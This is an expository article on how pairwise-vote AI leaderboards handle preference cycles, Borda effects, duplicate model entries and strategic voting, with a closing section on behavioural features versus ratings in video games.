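The study's human votes, on 400 prompts, could not have revealed a cycle in people's preferences, because no three models were all compared with one another. Voters compared Flan-T5-XXL with Flan-T5-XL and Dolly-v2-12b, and Dolly-v2-12b with Dolly-v2-7b.

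### Inconsistent AI judges

Many benchmarks replace human voters with an AI model that picks the better of two answers. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested two such judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They chose four trios of models and counted the instructions on which the judge's three choices were inconsistent. To limit the effect of answer order on the judge's choices, they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

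| Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was not far below that. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell the answers apart, so its choices reflected its biases. GPT-4-Turbo was most inconsistent when all three models were close, as expected of a judge that makes small errors.

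Xu and colleagues found that averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over the instructions removed all cycles among 20 models, which form 1,140 trios. A few cycles appeared when they made only one call per comparison and assigned the positions at random.

The averages still didn't fit a single scale perfectly. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline model, so changing the baseline changed the order. Xu and colleagues instead compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry to the results, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. This method needs more comparisons, since adding a model to a list of 20 takes 20 match-ups instead of one. They also propose a tournament that picks each opponent based on the results so far and needs only about five match-ups.

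Other attempts to make judges consistent have had less success. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates, with limited improvement.

Cycles are more common when results are averaged over few questions. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) used the judgments of ten AI judges on Arena-Hard to build 3,600 small contests, each with seven systems and five questions, and found at least one cycle in 34.7% of them. By comparison, coin-toss judging would produce a cycle in nearly every contest, because seven systems form 35 trios. Only 103 of the 1,249 cyclic contests stayed cyclic after smoothing with a simple model that can itself represent cycles. Most of the cycles were therefore probably noise, although smoothing can also erase weak cycles that are real.

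Cycles in a judge's comparisons can be a sign that the judge is unreliable. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had eight small open models compare summaries of news articles. They estimated a weight for each judge along with the ratings, much as *am-ELO* does for human voters. Judges that produced fewer cycles tended to get higher weights, with a correlation of 0.90. Using these weights raised the rank correlation with human scores slightly, from 49.4% with equal weights to 50.5%.

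But a judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer will never produce a cycle. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove such a bias if most judges share it.

### Pooled voters and prompts

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose a leaderboard's voters belong to three equal groups:

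| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | A | B | C |
| Novelists | B | C | A |
| Students | C | A | B |

Suppose programmers and students prefer model A to B, programmers and novelists prefer B to C, and novelists and students prefer C to A. If the three groups are the same size, each of these preferences gets two-thirds of the votes. The same happens if one person uses all three models and ranks them as the programmers do for code, as the novelists do for fiction and as the students do for homework. More votes will not remove the cycle, because it is a real feature of the pooled preferences.

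Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century, already knew of this effect, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). It is usually called the Condorcet paradox, after the philosopher who later formalised it.

Pooling can only produce cycles up to a certain strength, though. In any consistent ranking, at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true. If the same mix of voters and prompts decides all three pairs, the three win rates can therefore add up to at most 200%. The win rates in the worked example's 70% cycle add up to 210%, slightly more than pooling alone could explain.

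*Multiple latent orderings* proposes that much of the apparent inconsistency of AI models' preferences comes from such mixtures. Its model has several Bradley–Terry scales, each with its own set of strengths, and a chance α that a choice is random. For scale k, with strengths θ_k, the chance that i beats j is

α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−(θ_ki − θ_kj)))

The full model averages this over the scales. On simulated data, the fitting procedure accurately recovered up to four scales but did worse with five.

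Human preferences depend on the prompt. LMSYS took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4 against Llama 2 70B Chat. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Such differences can produce cycles if the order of the models also changes from topic to topic. This test could not show a cycle because it compared only two models.

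*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (May 2026) examined the effect of pooling votes on a leaderboard, using 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties among 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes, then separate rankings for each language, language family, task, and combination of language and task that had at least 50 votes. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the language-family rankings. Grok 4, one of the five, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

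The study argues that voters within a language agree much more than voters overall, and that the global ranking hides their differences. Several of its figures are weaker evidence than they seem. It reports that 72% of decisive votes are cancelled out by another voter's opposite choice on the same pair of models. But this would also happen if all voters had the same tastes and the better model in each pair won 64% of the time. The study also calculates that the top model has a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, which is 50 points lower, but it uses the wrong exponential base. The chance is 57% on Arena's scale.

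Small groups are a bigger problem. A ranking of 52 models has 51 free parameters, so a group of 50 votes can have more parameters than votes. Its ratings will spread widely by chance and fit the group's own votes closely. The study scored each ranking on the same votes used to fit it. Rankings by language fitted far better than the global ranking, and rankings by task fitted hardly better. Overfitting would produce the same pattern, because the language groups were often tiny and the task groups were large. Ratings also spread more widely in the language groups than in random groups of votes, which is some evidence of real disagreement if the random groups were equally small.

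### Separate rankings and portfolios

The obvious remedy for pooling is to publish a ranking for each language or type of task, as Arena does for several categories. In the three-group example, a separate ranking for each group would show that group's order exactly.

Splitting the votes by group leaves fewer for each ranking. By the earlier rule of 680/√n points, a model with 20,000 votes has a margin of error of about 5 points. If 1% of those votes are in Thai, its margin on a Thai leaderboard is 48 points. Splitting also helps only if the groups reflect how voters actually disagree, and two Thai speakers may want quite different things from a chatbot.

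*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* proposes as a compromise a "portfolio" of a few rankings, chosen so that nearly every vote agrees with at least one of them. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner at least a minimum chance of winning, such as 65%. The algorithm starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes until it reaches a target coverage. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. For a 65% threshold, the five came from Thai prompts, Dutch prompts on creative tasks, Japanese prompts on mathematics, Arabic prompts on code, and Romanian prompts that needed specialist knowledge.

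A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings agrees with it, and the study picks that ranking after the vote is known, so the 96% doesn't measure how well the portfolio predicts votes. Two exactly opposite rankings with wide gaps between neighbours would cover every possible vote but give readers no information. The algorithm may have favoured small groups because they tend to produce wide gaps. A fairer test would use each vote's language and task to assign it to a ranking in advance, then measure log loss on held-out votes.

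### Ratings with a cyclic part

Another repair keeps one leaderboard but gives each model more than one number. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, introduced multidimensional Elo, which adds a cyclic term to the usual difference in ratings. In its simplest form, each model has a strength r and two coordinates, x and y:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j)))

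Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the new term, so the two models' chances of winning still add up to 100%. The model can reproduce the 70% cycle with three equal strengths and three points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.99. The new term is 0.99² × sin 120°, or 0.85, for each pair, which gives a 70% chance in all three comparisons.

This improvement requires about three numbers per model instead of one, so it needs more data, and readers can no longer compare two models by subtracting their ratings. When there are few direct battles, the extra numbers may describe noise. For pairs that have never been compared directly, the cyclic term is also an extrapolation.

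Researchers also disagree about how to separate strength from cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues first calculate an ordinary strength from each model's log-odds against the others, then fit the cyclic term to the remainder. Bertrand and colleagues decompose all the log-odds at once, without requiring the transitive part to be an Elo score.

The split is easy to calculate for three models. If w_AB is the log-odds of A beating B, the cyclic part is the average around the loop:

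(w_AB + w_BC + w_CA)/3

Bradley–Terry requires this to be zero, but in the worked cycle it is 0.847, or 147 Elo points. For larger comparison graphs, researchers use the Hodge decomposition. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes how it separates a part consistent with a global ranking from cycles among three items and from longer loops.

Liu and colleagues instead address the need to publish a single list even when the results are cyclic. They look for the order that makes the pairwise win rates most probable, so the list should contradict the weakest evidence. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 55%, the best order is A, B, C, which contradicts only the 55%. Finding the best order is usually very slow for long lists, but their method is fast if coordinates like x and y describe all the log-odds. On the cyclic contests between AI systems, the shortfall from the best possible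 order was 44% smaller for the method's lists than for lists based on average win rates. Such a list ranks the systems but doesn't show how far apart they are, and if all three rates in the example were 70%, three orders would tie for best.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' second proposal treats the table of results as a game. Two players each choose a model, and each is paid according to how well their model does against the other's. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and a strategy may be a mixture, such as choosing each model a third of the time. Where there are several equilibria, the method takes the most evenly spread one. A model's rating is its average result against that mixture:

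rating of i = Σ_j p_j w_ij

Here p_j is the weight of model j in the equilibrium, and w_ij is the log-odds of i beating j. In the worked cycle, each model has a weight of one-third and all three ratings are zero, however many battles each pair has had. Adding copies of a model doesn't change the ratings either, which was the method's main purpose.

Nash averaging becomes less useful when one model beats all the others, because the equilibrium then consists of that model alone. In LMSYS's table, GPT-4 Turbo beat each of the other 11 models at least 68% of the time. Nash averaging would rate those models only by their results against GPT-4 Turbo, so most of the votes would have no effect on the ratings. Llama 2 70B and Claude 2.1 would have about the same rating because each won 24% of its battles against GPT-4 Turbo, although Claude 2.1 won 58% of its battles against Llama 2 70B.

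The method also requires a win rate for every pair, including pairs that have never met. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that the method is defined only for two-player zero-sum games, and offers a way to rate players in other games that is also unaffected by copies.

### Scores without a fixed scale

A leaderboard can also define what it wants to report without assuming that strengths lie on a scale. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, start from μ(x), the table of every model's chance of beating every other on prompt x. A function F turns this table into scores, and the leaderboard reports their average over prompts:

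θ = average of F(μ(x))

F might give each model's average chance of beating the others (the Borda score), the share of time a random walk spends on each model, or the Bradley–Terry strengths closest to the table's log-odds. All three rate the models in the 70% cycle as equal, whichever pair has few comparisons.

Frauen and colleagues estimate the scores by training a machine-learning model to predict the chances, then using the recorded votes to correct its errors. The predictions may come from an AI judge, and the confidence intervals are designed to remain valid even if the judge is biased. In 2024, LMSYS proposed a related score based on the log-odds along every chain of pairs that leads to a model. This score equals the Bradley–Terry strength if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and remains well defined if preferences are cyclic.

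For these scores, Frauen and colleagues assume that every pair of models has some chance of meeting on every kind of prompt, which is false on a sparse leaderboard. The prediction model then has to supply the missing results, with no votes from those matchups to correct it. The scores also don't predict how one model will do against another. Equal scores for A, B and C are a fair summary of the cycle, but a user choosing between A and C would still want to know that C beats A 70% of the time.

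### How well a single scale fits

The case for keeping Bradley–Terry is that large cycles seem to be rare. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), which develops models for cyclic data, makes this point about pairwise competitions in general. By the formula above, the larger cycle in LMSYS's table has a cyclic part of about 30 points, with a margin of error of about 31, and the other has a cyclic part of 9 points. Both are far below the 147 points in the worked example and could be due to chance.

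*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time in a public set of early Arena votes, so it clearly ranked first. But the win rates did not form a complete order, and they also violated stronger transitivity conditions. Cycles among the lower models matter less to a reader who only wants the best one.

Tang and colleagues found that many real datasets depart from the assumptions of Bradley–Terry, yet Elo often predicted their results better than multidimensional Elo and methods that treat each pair separately. They attribute this largely to sparse data. A few hundred battles are enough to estimate one rating per model, but estimating a cyclic term takes many battles between particular pairs of models.

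Good predictions don't guarantee the right order at the top, though. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 54% of the time instead of 70%. Ignoring the cycle raises the log loss by just 0.003 when each pair has the same number of battles. But if A and B meet 1,000 times, B and C 1,000 times, and A and C only 100 times, the fitted ratings are +21 for A, 0 for B and −21 for C. A is then rated 42 points above C, although C wins 54% of their battles. Reweighting the pairs would correct this if A and C had met often enough.

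A leaderboard can look for such errors by comparing each pair's actual win rate with the rate predicted from the two models' ratings. Detecting a difference of four percentage points takes about 600 battles between the two models, but Arena's text leaderboard averages only about 100 votes per pair. Tang and colleagues note that transitivity is hard to test when most pairs have never been compared directly.

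## How other models on the list change a model's rank

A Bradley–Terry fit ranks models on a single scale even when people's preferences don't follow one. If every pair has been compared equally often, the fit orders the models by Borda score, which is each model's average chance of beating the other models on the list. That average depends on which models are listed, so adding one can reverse the order of two others even if no voter has changed their mind about those two.

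### The Borda score

Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proposed a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, first place earns three points, second place two and third place one. A candidate therefore gains a point each time a voter places it above a rival, so ranking candidates by points gives the same order as ranking them by their average chance of being preferred to a rival.

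Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a Bradley–Terry fit produces this same order when it has many comparisons, spread equally across all pairs. They were studying how developers train chatbots on the pooled preferences of people with different tastes, so their proof does not require the votes to follow the Bradley–Terry model. They note that Rajkumar and Agarwal published similar results in 2014.

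The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If A's fitted strength is higher than B's, A has a higher predicted chance than B of beating every third model, and more than a 50% chance of beating B. A's predicted average win rate is therefore higher than B's, so its actual average is too. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that if the fit penalises large strengths, the difference between a model's predicted and actual averages is proportional to its fitted strength.

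Suppose a leaderboard has only two models, A and B. A beats B 55% of the time, so it leads by 35 points. Then a weak model, C, joins the list. C loses to B 90% of the time but to A only 60% of the time.

| | Average win rate before C | Average win rate after C | Rating relative to A after C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 57.5% | 0 |
| B | 45% | 67.5% | +51 |
| C | – | 25% | −166 |

With equal numbers of battles, B now leads by 51 points, and the curve predicts that B beats A 57% of the time, but B still wins only 45% of their battles. A comes second even though it beats both of the other models.

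If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, adding C would change the order of A and B only by chance. A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, so B should beat C about 55% of the time. B actually beats C 90% of the time, which causes the reversal.

The number of battles with C also affects which model leads. If A and B battle C equally often, B takes the lead once each has had more than a third as many battles with C as A and B have had with each other. A site could therefore change the leader by showing C more often. Arena's reweighting, which gives each pair similar weight, brings its order closer to the Borda order. The match can't be exact, because many pairs on its text leaderboard have never met.

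### Whether a third model should matter

The reversal breaks a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ranking of two options should depend only on people's preferences between those two. In his impossibility theorem, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while satisfying this principle, respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls the principle controversial.

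A leaderboard could satisfy the principle if it compared each pair of models by majority vote alone. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that such comparisons stay the same when other models join or leave, whereas average win rates do not. But majorities can form cycles, which don't give a ranking.

The usual argument for the principle is that it prevents spoilers, candidates who can't win but can change who wins. It also suits a reader choosing between A and B, who wants to know which one people prefer. The answer is A, no matter how badly C does against B.

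Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that the principle is too strict because it excludes evidence about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 45 voters rank X first, Z second and Y third, while 55 voters rank Y first, X second and Z third. Under Borda's rule, X gets 245 points and Y gets 210. If the 45 voters then move Z to last place, Y gets 255 and overtakes X, although every voter still ranks X and Y in the same order. Maskin thinks this can be reasonable, because the 45 voters probably preferred X to Y more strongly when they placed Z between them than when they placed Z last.

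Maskin therefore proposes a weaker principle, which lets the ranking of two options also depend on how many others each voter places between them. This principle still rules out ordinary spoilers, and he proves that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies it along with several mild conditions.

A similar argument applies to AI models. The win rates of A, B and C in the earlier example could arise if voters ranked the three models' answers like this:

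| Share of prompts | Best answer | Second | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | B | A |
| 5% | B | A | C |

A gives the best answer more often than B, but it also gives the worst answer on 40% of prompts, while B never does. Other rankings of the answers could produce the same win rates, but as long as each voter ranks the three answers consistently, A must be worst on at least 30% of prompts and B on at most 10%. Someone who can't check every answer might sensibly choose B. This difference shows up only in the battles with C, so those battles are relevant to the choice between A and B even though nobody would choose C.

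This defence of the Borda score is weaker if companies can choose which models join the list. Maskin's inference about strength of preference assumes that nothing but the votes distinguishes one option from another. That assumption fails if a company enters C because it knows C will help A. The Borda score also averages over the whole list, which on Arena includes hundreds of models that few people would still consider using.

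Performance against a set of opponents is a reasonable target for a general ranking, but someone without a stake in the result should choose the opponents. A leaderboard could name a fixed set of reference models, report each model's average win rate against them, and publish head-to-head results for readers choosing between two models. Adding a new model would then not change existing scores. On Arena's agent leaderboard, too, new models change the scores of those already listed.

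### Copies of a model

A simple way to change the field is to add copies of a model. In 1987, the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones, the principle that adding a duplicate of a candidate should not change the outcome. Borda's rule violates this principle. If ten copies of C join the list instead of one, B's average win rate rises to 85.9% and A's only to 59.5%. A's maker could win back first place by entering A six times, which would give A an average of 52.1% and B 51.4%. Each copy of A would have a fairly even contest with the other copies, while B would face more opponents that usually beat it.

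Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small experiment on training a reward model. An AI model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When the researchers fitted scores to the original comparisons, descriptions about romance scored highest. After they added near-copies of some descriptions, the ones about art scored highest instead.

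Entering copies of a model can also help a company when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because each copy gets its own votes and so its own random error in its rating. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the lottery-ticket effect in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies of its model instead of one, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or 53%. Unlike in private testing, every copy is public, but the company still gains.

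A copy also adds a competitor for every other model, which may help or hurt the copy's maker. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. An extra copy then helps the maker whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a ranking the maker cares about.

To estimate how much copies improve a model's rank, the researchers treated the scores Arena published on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. They then gave each model between one and five copies and recorded the rank of the best one. On the Coding, Expert and Multi-turn leaderboards, which averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single copy moved some models up by about eight places. Those models were in tight clusters, where a few points gained by chance are enough to pass several rivals. Copies helped much less on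 the text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair, and hardly at all for the very best and worst models.

### Rules that resist copies

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires each company to rank its own models before voting starts. The site fits ratings as usual, then gives each model a published score equal to the lowest of its own rating and the ratings of the models the company ranked above it.

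Suppose a company enters two copies of a model, and the one it listed first gets 1490 while the other gets 1510. The company's best score is 1510 under the ordinary method, but the new rule gives both copies 1490. If the ratings were reversed, the new rule would leave them at 1510 and 1490. Under this rule, the company's best score is always that of the copy it listed first, so entering a second copy doesn't give it another chance at a lucky high score.

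In the simulations, this rule reduced the average gain from copies to about zero, although a few models still rose by up to two places. The rule also brought the overall ranking closer to the true one when companies ranked their own models correctly, and usually even when they made mistakes.

But companies might have reasons to rank their models dishonestly. A company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one might list the open one first, so that bad luck for the closed model couldn't keep the open one out of first place among open models. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately to each leaderboard, which makes honest ranking the best strategy but can put the same two models in different orders on different leaderboards. They also suggest ignoring a company's ranking where the votes clearly contradict it.

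The rule doesn't yet suit a leaderboard that accepts models continuously. A company could enter copies one at a time and list each new one above the last until one scored well by chance. The rule also adjusts scores only after the fit, so it would not undo the advantage that copies of C give B in the earlier example.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to give near-duplicates less weight when fitting the scores, so ten copies of C together count about as much as one. In their Paris experiment, adding the copies then left the scores roughly unchanged. To use this remedy, a leaderboard operator would need a reliable measure of how similar two models are, and a company could make small changes to disguise a copy. Even a perfect measure would not remove the effect of the first C.

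Other rules, such as Ranked Pairs, start from the pairwise results. Ranked Pairs accepts majority results from the most decisive to the least, skipping any that would complete a cycle. It puts A first in the example, and in ordinary elections, adding copies doesn't change its winner. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested a range of ranking methods on simulated results for eight agents, then added eight copies. Errors in ranking the original eight generally increased, so copies can also make it harder to learn the right order from limited data.

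Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, examine a method that assigns each model a probability instead of a rating. It uses the margin between each pair:

M_ij = (wins by i − wins by j) / (battles between i and j)

The method gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. In the example, A gets 100% because it beats both rivals. Adding copies of C would change nothing, and copies of A would share A's 100%. The method is close to Nash averaging and has a similar drawback, since it identifies a group of winners but doesn't rank the rest. It also treats pairs that have never met as evenly matched, which is a poor guess when one model is new and the other is from 2023.

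The winners can also depend heavily on who votes. On a set of Arena votes, the method chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that model did noticeably worse with some language groups. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose "robust lotteries", which maximise the win rate in the least favourable group. Their robust lottery spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

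### *Leaderboard Hacking*

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether known weaknesses of Borda's rule carry over to AI leaderboards. They used a public set of about 100,000 Arena battles among 55 models and tried to raise each model's rank in three ways.

Strategic voting includes dishonest votes in battles between other models, since a loss lowers a rival's average. Strategic nomination adds copies of another model that the favoured one does unusually well against. Strategic prompting adds honest votes on a kind of prompt that suits the favoured model, which works because the fit counts every vote equally, whatever the prompt.

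| Strategy | Limit in the experiment | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, recalculating the ratings before each vote | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Voting by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Nomination | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Prompting | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both limits | 45 places |

The largest gains were unusual. Nomination usually moved a model by one to seven places, and the combined strategy moved only nine of the 55 models by more than ten. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, or 2% of the total. As in the simulations by Hays and colleagues, the models that moved most easily tended to have many others just above them.

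Other models also affect a model's rank when nobody is cheating. Fleisig and colleagues removed each family of models in turn, such as all the Claude models, and found that this could move an unrelated model by up to four places. Removing the same number of battles at random produced some of this movement, but not all of it. The size of the effect varies between datasets. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from MT-bench, which removed 30% of the battles, and the remaining models stayed in the same order. The same test on their Arena data changed five of the top ten places.

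The experiments probably exaggerate what an attacker could do. They did not test the strategies on a live site, where Arena's fraud detection might catch unusual voting. The main voting results assume that voters know which models they are judging. The nomination strategy requires a site to accept up to ten copies of one model, and the site's operator can refuse them.

Luck probably also inflated some of the prompting results. The researchers chose the language in which a model ranked highest, sometimes from as few as 20 battles, and then added up to 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language. A win rate from 20 battles has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so some of the chosen models were probably lucky. Copying their battles gave those lucky results more weight, whereas new votes would not have repeated them. But in a second test, which grouped prompts by broad traits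 such as creativity and mathematics, models still gained up to 14 places, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its total votes, so Arena's smaller leaderboards are easier to manipulate than its larger ones. If that holds for Arena's text leaderboard, which has 9.24 million votes, an attacker would need about 185,000 votes, or 2% of the total.

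### Defences

Fleisig and colleagues suggest limiting how many similar models can enter at once. They also propose changing the fit, based on a variant of Borda's rule that gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. Low places then matter less, so adding weak candidates has less effect. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda rule in some elections, and Nauru has used the variant. Researchers have documented successful strategic voting and nomination in Kiribati, but these tactics seem much less effective in Nauru.

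For AI models, the modified fit first ranks the models by their head-to-head results. A win by the model in place r then gets the weight

w = (1 − β) + β/r

where β is 0 for the ordinary fit and 1 for the full variant. The researchers tested five values of β against strategic nomination:

| β | Average gain in places | Largest gain in places | Rank correlation with the ordinary fit |
|---|---|---|---|
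| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 |

They prefer a β of 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly raises the average gain. A β of 0.5 looks at least as good, because it lowers both and stays closer to the original ranking. Either value favours models that are already near the top. With a β of 0.75, a win by the tenth-ranked model counts about a third as much as a win by the first, so the first would come out ahead even if each had won half of their battles against the other.

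A site could counter strategic voting by requiring users to log in, looking for people whose votes always help the same model, and preventing anyone from skipping large numbers of battles.

Strategic prompting is harder to police because the votes are honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight, so that many Hungarian prompts would count no more than a few. But a few Hungarian votes would then have as much influence as millions of English ones, which would make the ratings noisier and let an attacker change them with far fewer votes. Weighting each group by its usual share of real prompts would avoid this, but the operator would still have to choose the groups and decide what their usual shares are.

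## Behavioural features against ratings in video games

Video games are good for testing whether behavioural data can improve on ratings that use only results, because a game can record how far each player moved, how many opponents they killed and how long they survived, as well as who won. Several researchers have reported that such features predict later matches better than ratings do. If that held generally, an AI leaderboard based only on votes would waste much of its data.

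The most direct comparison of behavioural features with ratings is largely a comparison of two ways of using match results. Later systems give better evidence that behavioural data helps, mainly when players are new or when a team's result doesn't show what each member did.

### Nine features against three ratings

*Player Modeling using Behavioral Signals in Competitive Online Games* (2021), by Dehpanah and colleagues, covers more than 75,000 solo matches of a battle royale game, in which many players fight until only one is left. The researchers calculated nine features from players' records, including "rank ratio" (a player's average placement in earlier matches), survival time, number of games played, and distances walked and ridden. They used each feature alone to predict players' finishing order, and compared these predictions with those of Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill.

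| Players | Best rating system | Best feature | Winning feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4% | 61.3% | Rank ratio |
| Top-tier | 79.1% | 85.1% | Rank ratio |
| Frequent | 63.8% | 86.4% | Games played |

The percentages are NDCG scores, which measure how well a predicted order matches the real one and give most weight to the top places. Search engine researchers developed NDCG to judge lists of results. In their 2020 paper on free-for-all games, Dehpanah and colleagues adapted it to matches with this formula:

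NDCG = (1/IDCG) × Σ 1/log₂(i + 1) × 1/(1 + error_i)

Here i is a position in the list, and error_i is how many places off the prediction for that player was. An exact prediction gets a credit of 1, a prediction one place off gets 1/2, and one nine places off gets 1/10. The first position has a weight of 1, the tenth 0.29 and the hundredth 0.15. IDCG normalises the score to at most 100%.

### What a random order would score

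A score of 57.4% is not necessarily better than chance, because a random order would not necessarily score 50% on this scale. Its score would depend on how IDCG is defined, and the 2020 paper describes IDCG only as a normalising factor.

If IDCG is the total for a perfect prediction, a random order of 100 players would score about 7%. This reading doesn't fit the 2020 results, in which Elo scored 90% for the best players. Elo put only about 10% of those players in exactly the right place, so on this reading its score could not have exceeded about 61%, even if it had been just one place off for everyone else.

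IDCG usually means the highest total that the same credits could reach in any order. Under that definition, a random order of 100 players would score slightly over 50%. This fits better with TrueSkill's score of about 45% on the best players' first games, when it had no data on them. If the 2021 study used the same formula, its scores of 57.4% and 61.3% for all players are only modestly above chance.

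When the credits depend on errors, the usual definition of NDCG can also give a perfect score to a bad prediction. If a prediction swaps the top 50 players with the bottom 50, so that everyone is exactly 50 places off, all the credits are equal. No rearrangement can improve the total, so the prediction scores 100%. A difference of a few points in NDCG is therefore weak evidence that one method orders players better than another.

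Scores for all players are also low because many players have little or no history. In the 2020 data, from *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds*, almost half of the players appeared in only one match. Neither a rating nor an average of past behaviour can help predict how a player will do in their first match.

### Whether the winning features are behavioural

Rank ratio, the feature that performed best among all players and top-tier players, is an average of past results. A system that uses it therefore needs only match placements and, like Elo, is outcome-only. In their 2020 paper, Dehpanah and colleagues had used a very similar predictor, a player's placement in their last match, as a "naive baseline". Across all players, this baseline predicted exact places more accurately than Elo, Glicko or TrueSkill.

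A simple average can do well against Elo here partly because of how the researchers adapted Elo to large matches. Their 2020 version treats a match among 100 players as 4,950 separate contests and divides each player's score by that number. With a K of 10, an average player who wins the whole match gains

10 × (99 − 49.5)/4,950 = 0.1 points

Even 100 victories would add only about 10 points, so differences in rating hardly affect the expected scores. Elo then does little more than add up how far above the middle each player has finished, regardless of the opposition. A player who came 45th in each of 20 matches would have a higher rating than one who won their only match. If the 2021 study kept these settings, its comparison of rank ratio with Elo was close to comparing the average of a player's placements with their total.

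Survival time is also nearly a match result, because players in a solo battle royale match place higher the longer they survive.

Distance travelled is less directly tied to the result, and its advantage over ratings was much smaller. Among all players, walking distance scored 58.6% and riding distance 58.5%, compared with 57.4% for the best rating system. Even these features partly reflect past placements, because players who die early have less time to travel.

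The large gain for frequent players has a different problem because the researchers selected this group by number of games played, which was also the group's best feature. Ranking players by that count puts frequent players near the top of almost any match, which works well if experienced players usually beat newcomers. This may help in arranging fair matches, but it doesn't show that how someone plays is a better guide to their skill than their results.

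### Choosing the best of nine

Picking the best of nine features after seeing the scores could also inflate the gain, but luck alone would add little for the full set of players. Even if single-match scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 75,000 matches would have a standard error of 0.07 points. The best of nine equally good features would then score about 0.1 points too high.

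A bigger concern is that the nine features measure different things, and all nine get another chance to fit with each group of players. Rank ratio did best in two groups, and the number of games played did best in one. A matchmaking service has to choose a feature before the matches, so a fairer test would choose the feature using one set of matches and score it on another.

The 2021 study left combining features with ratings to future work. That is the test most needed for a leaderboard, because the people running it already have results and need to know what behavioural data would add. A feature that predicts poorly alone might still improve a rating if it contains information the rating lacks, while rank ratio might add almost nothing even if it predicts well alone.

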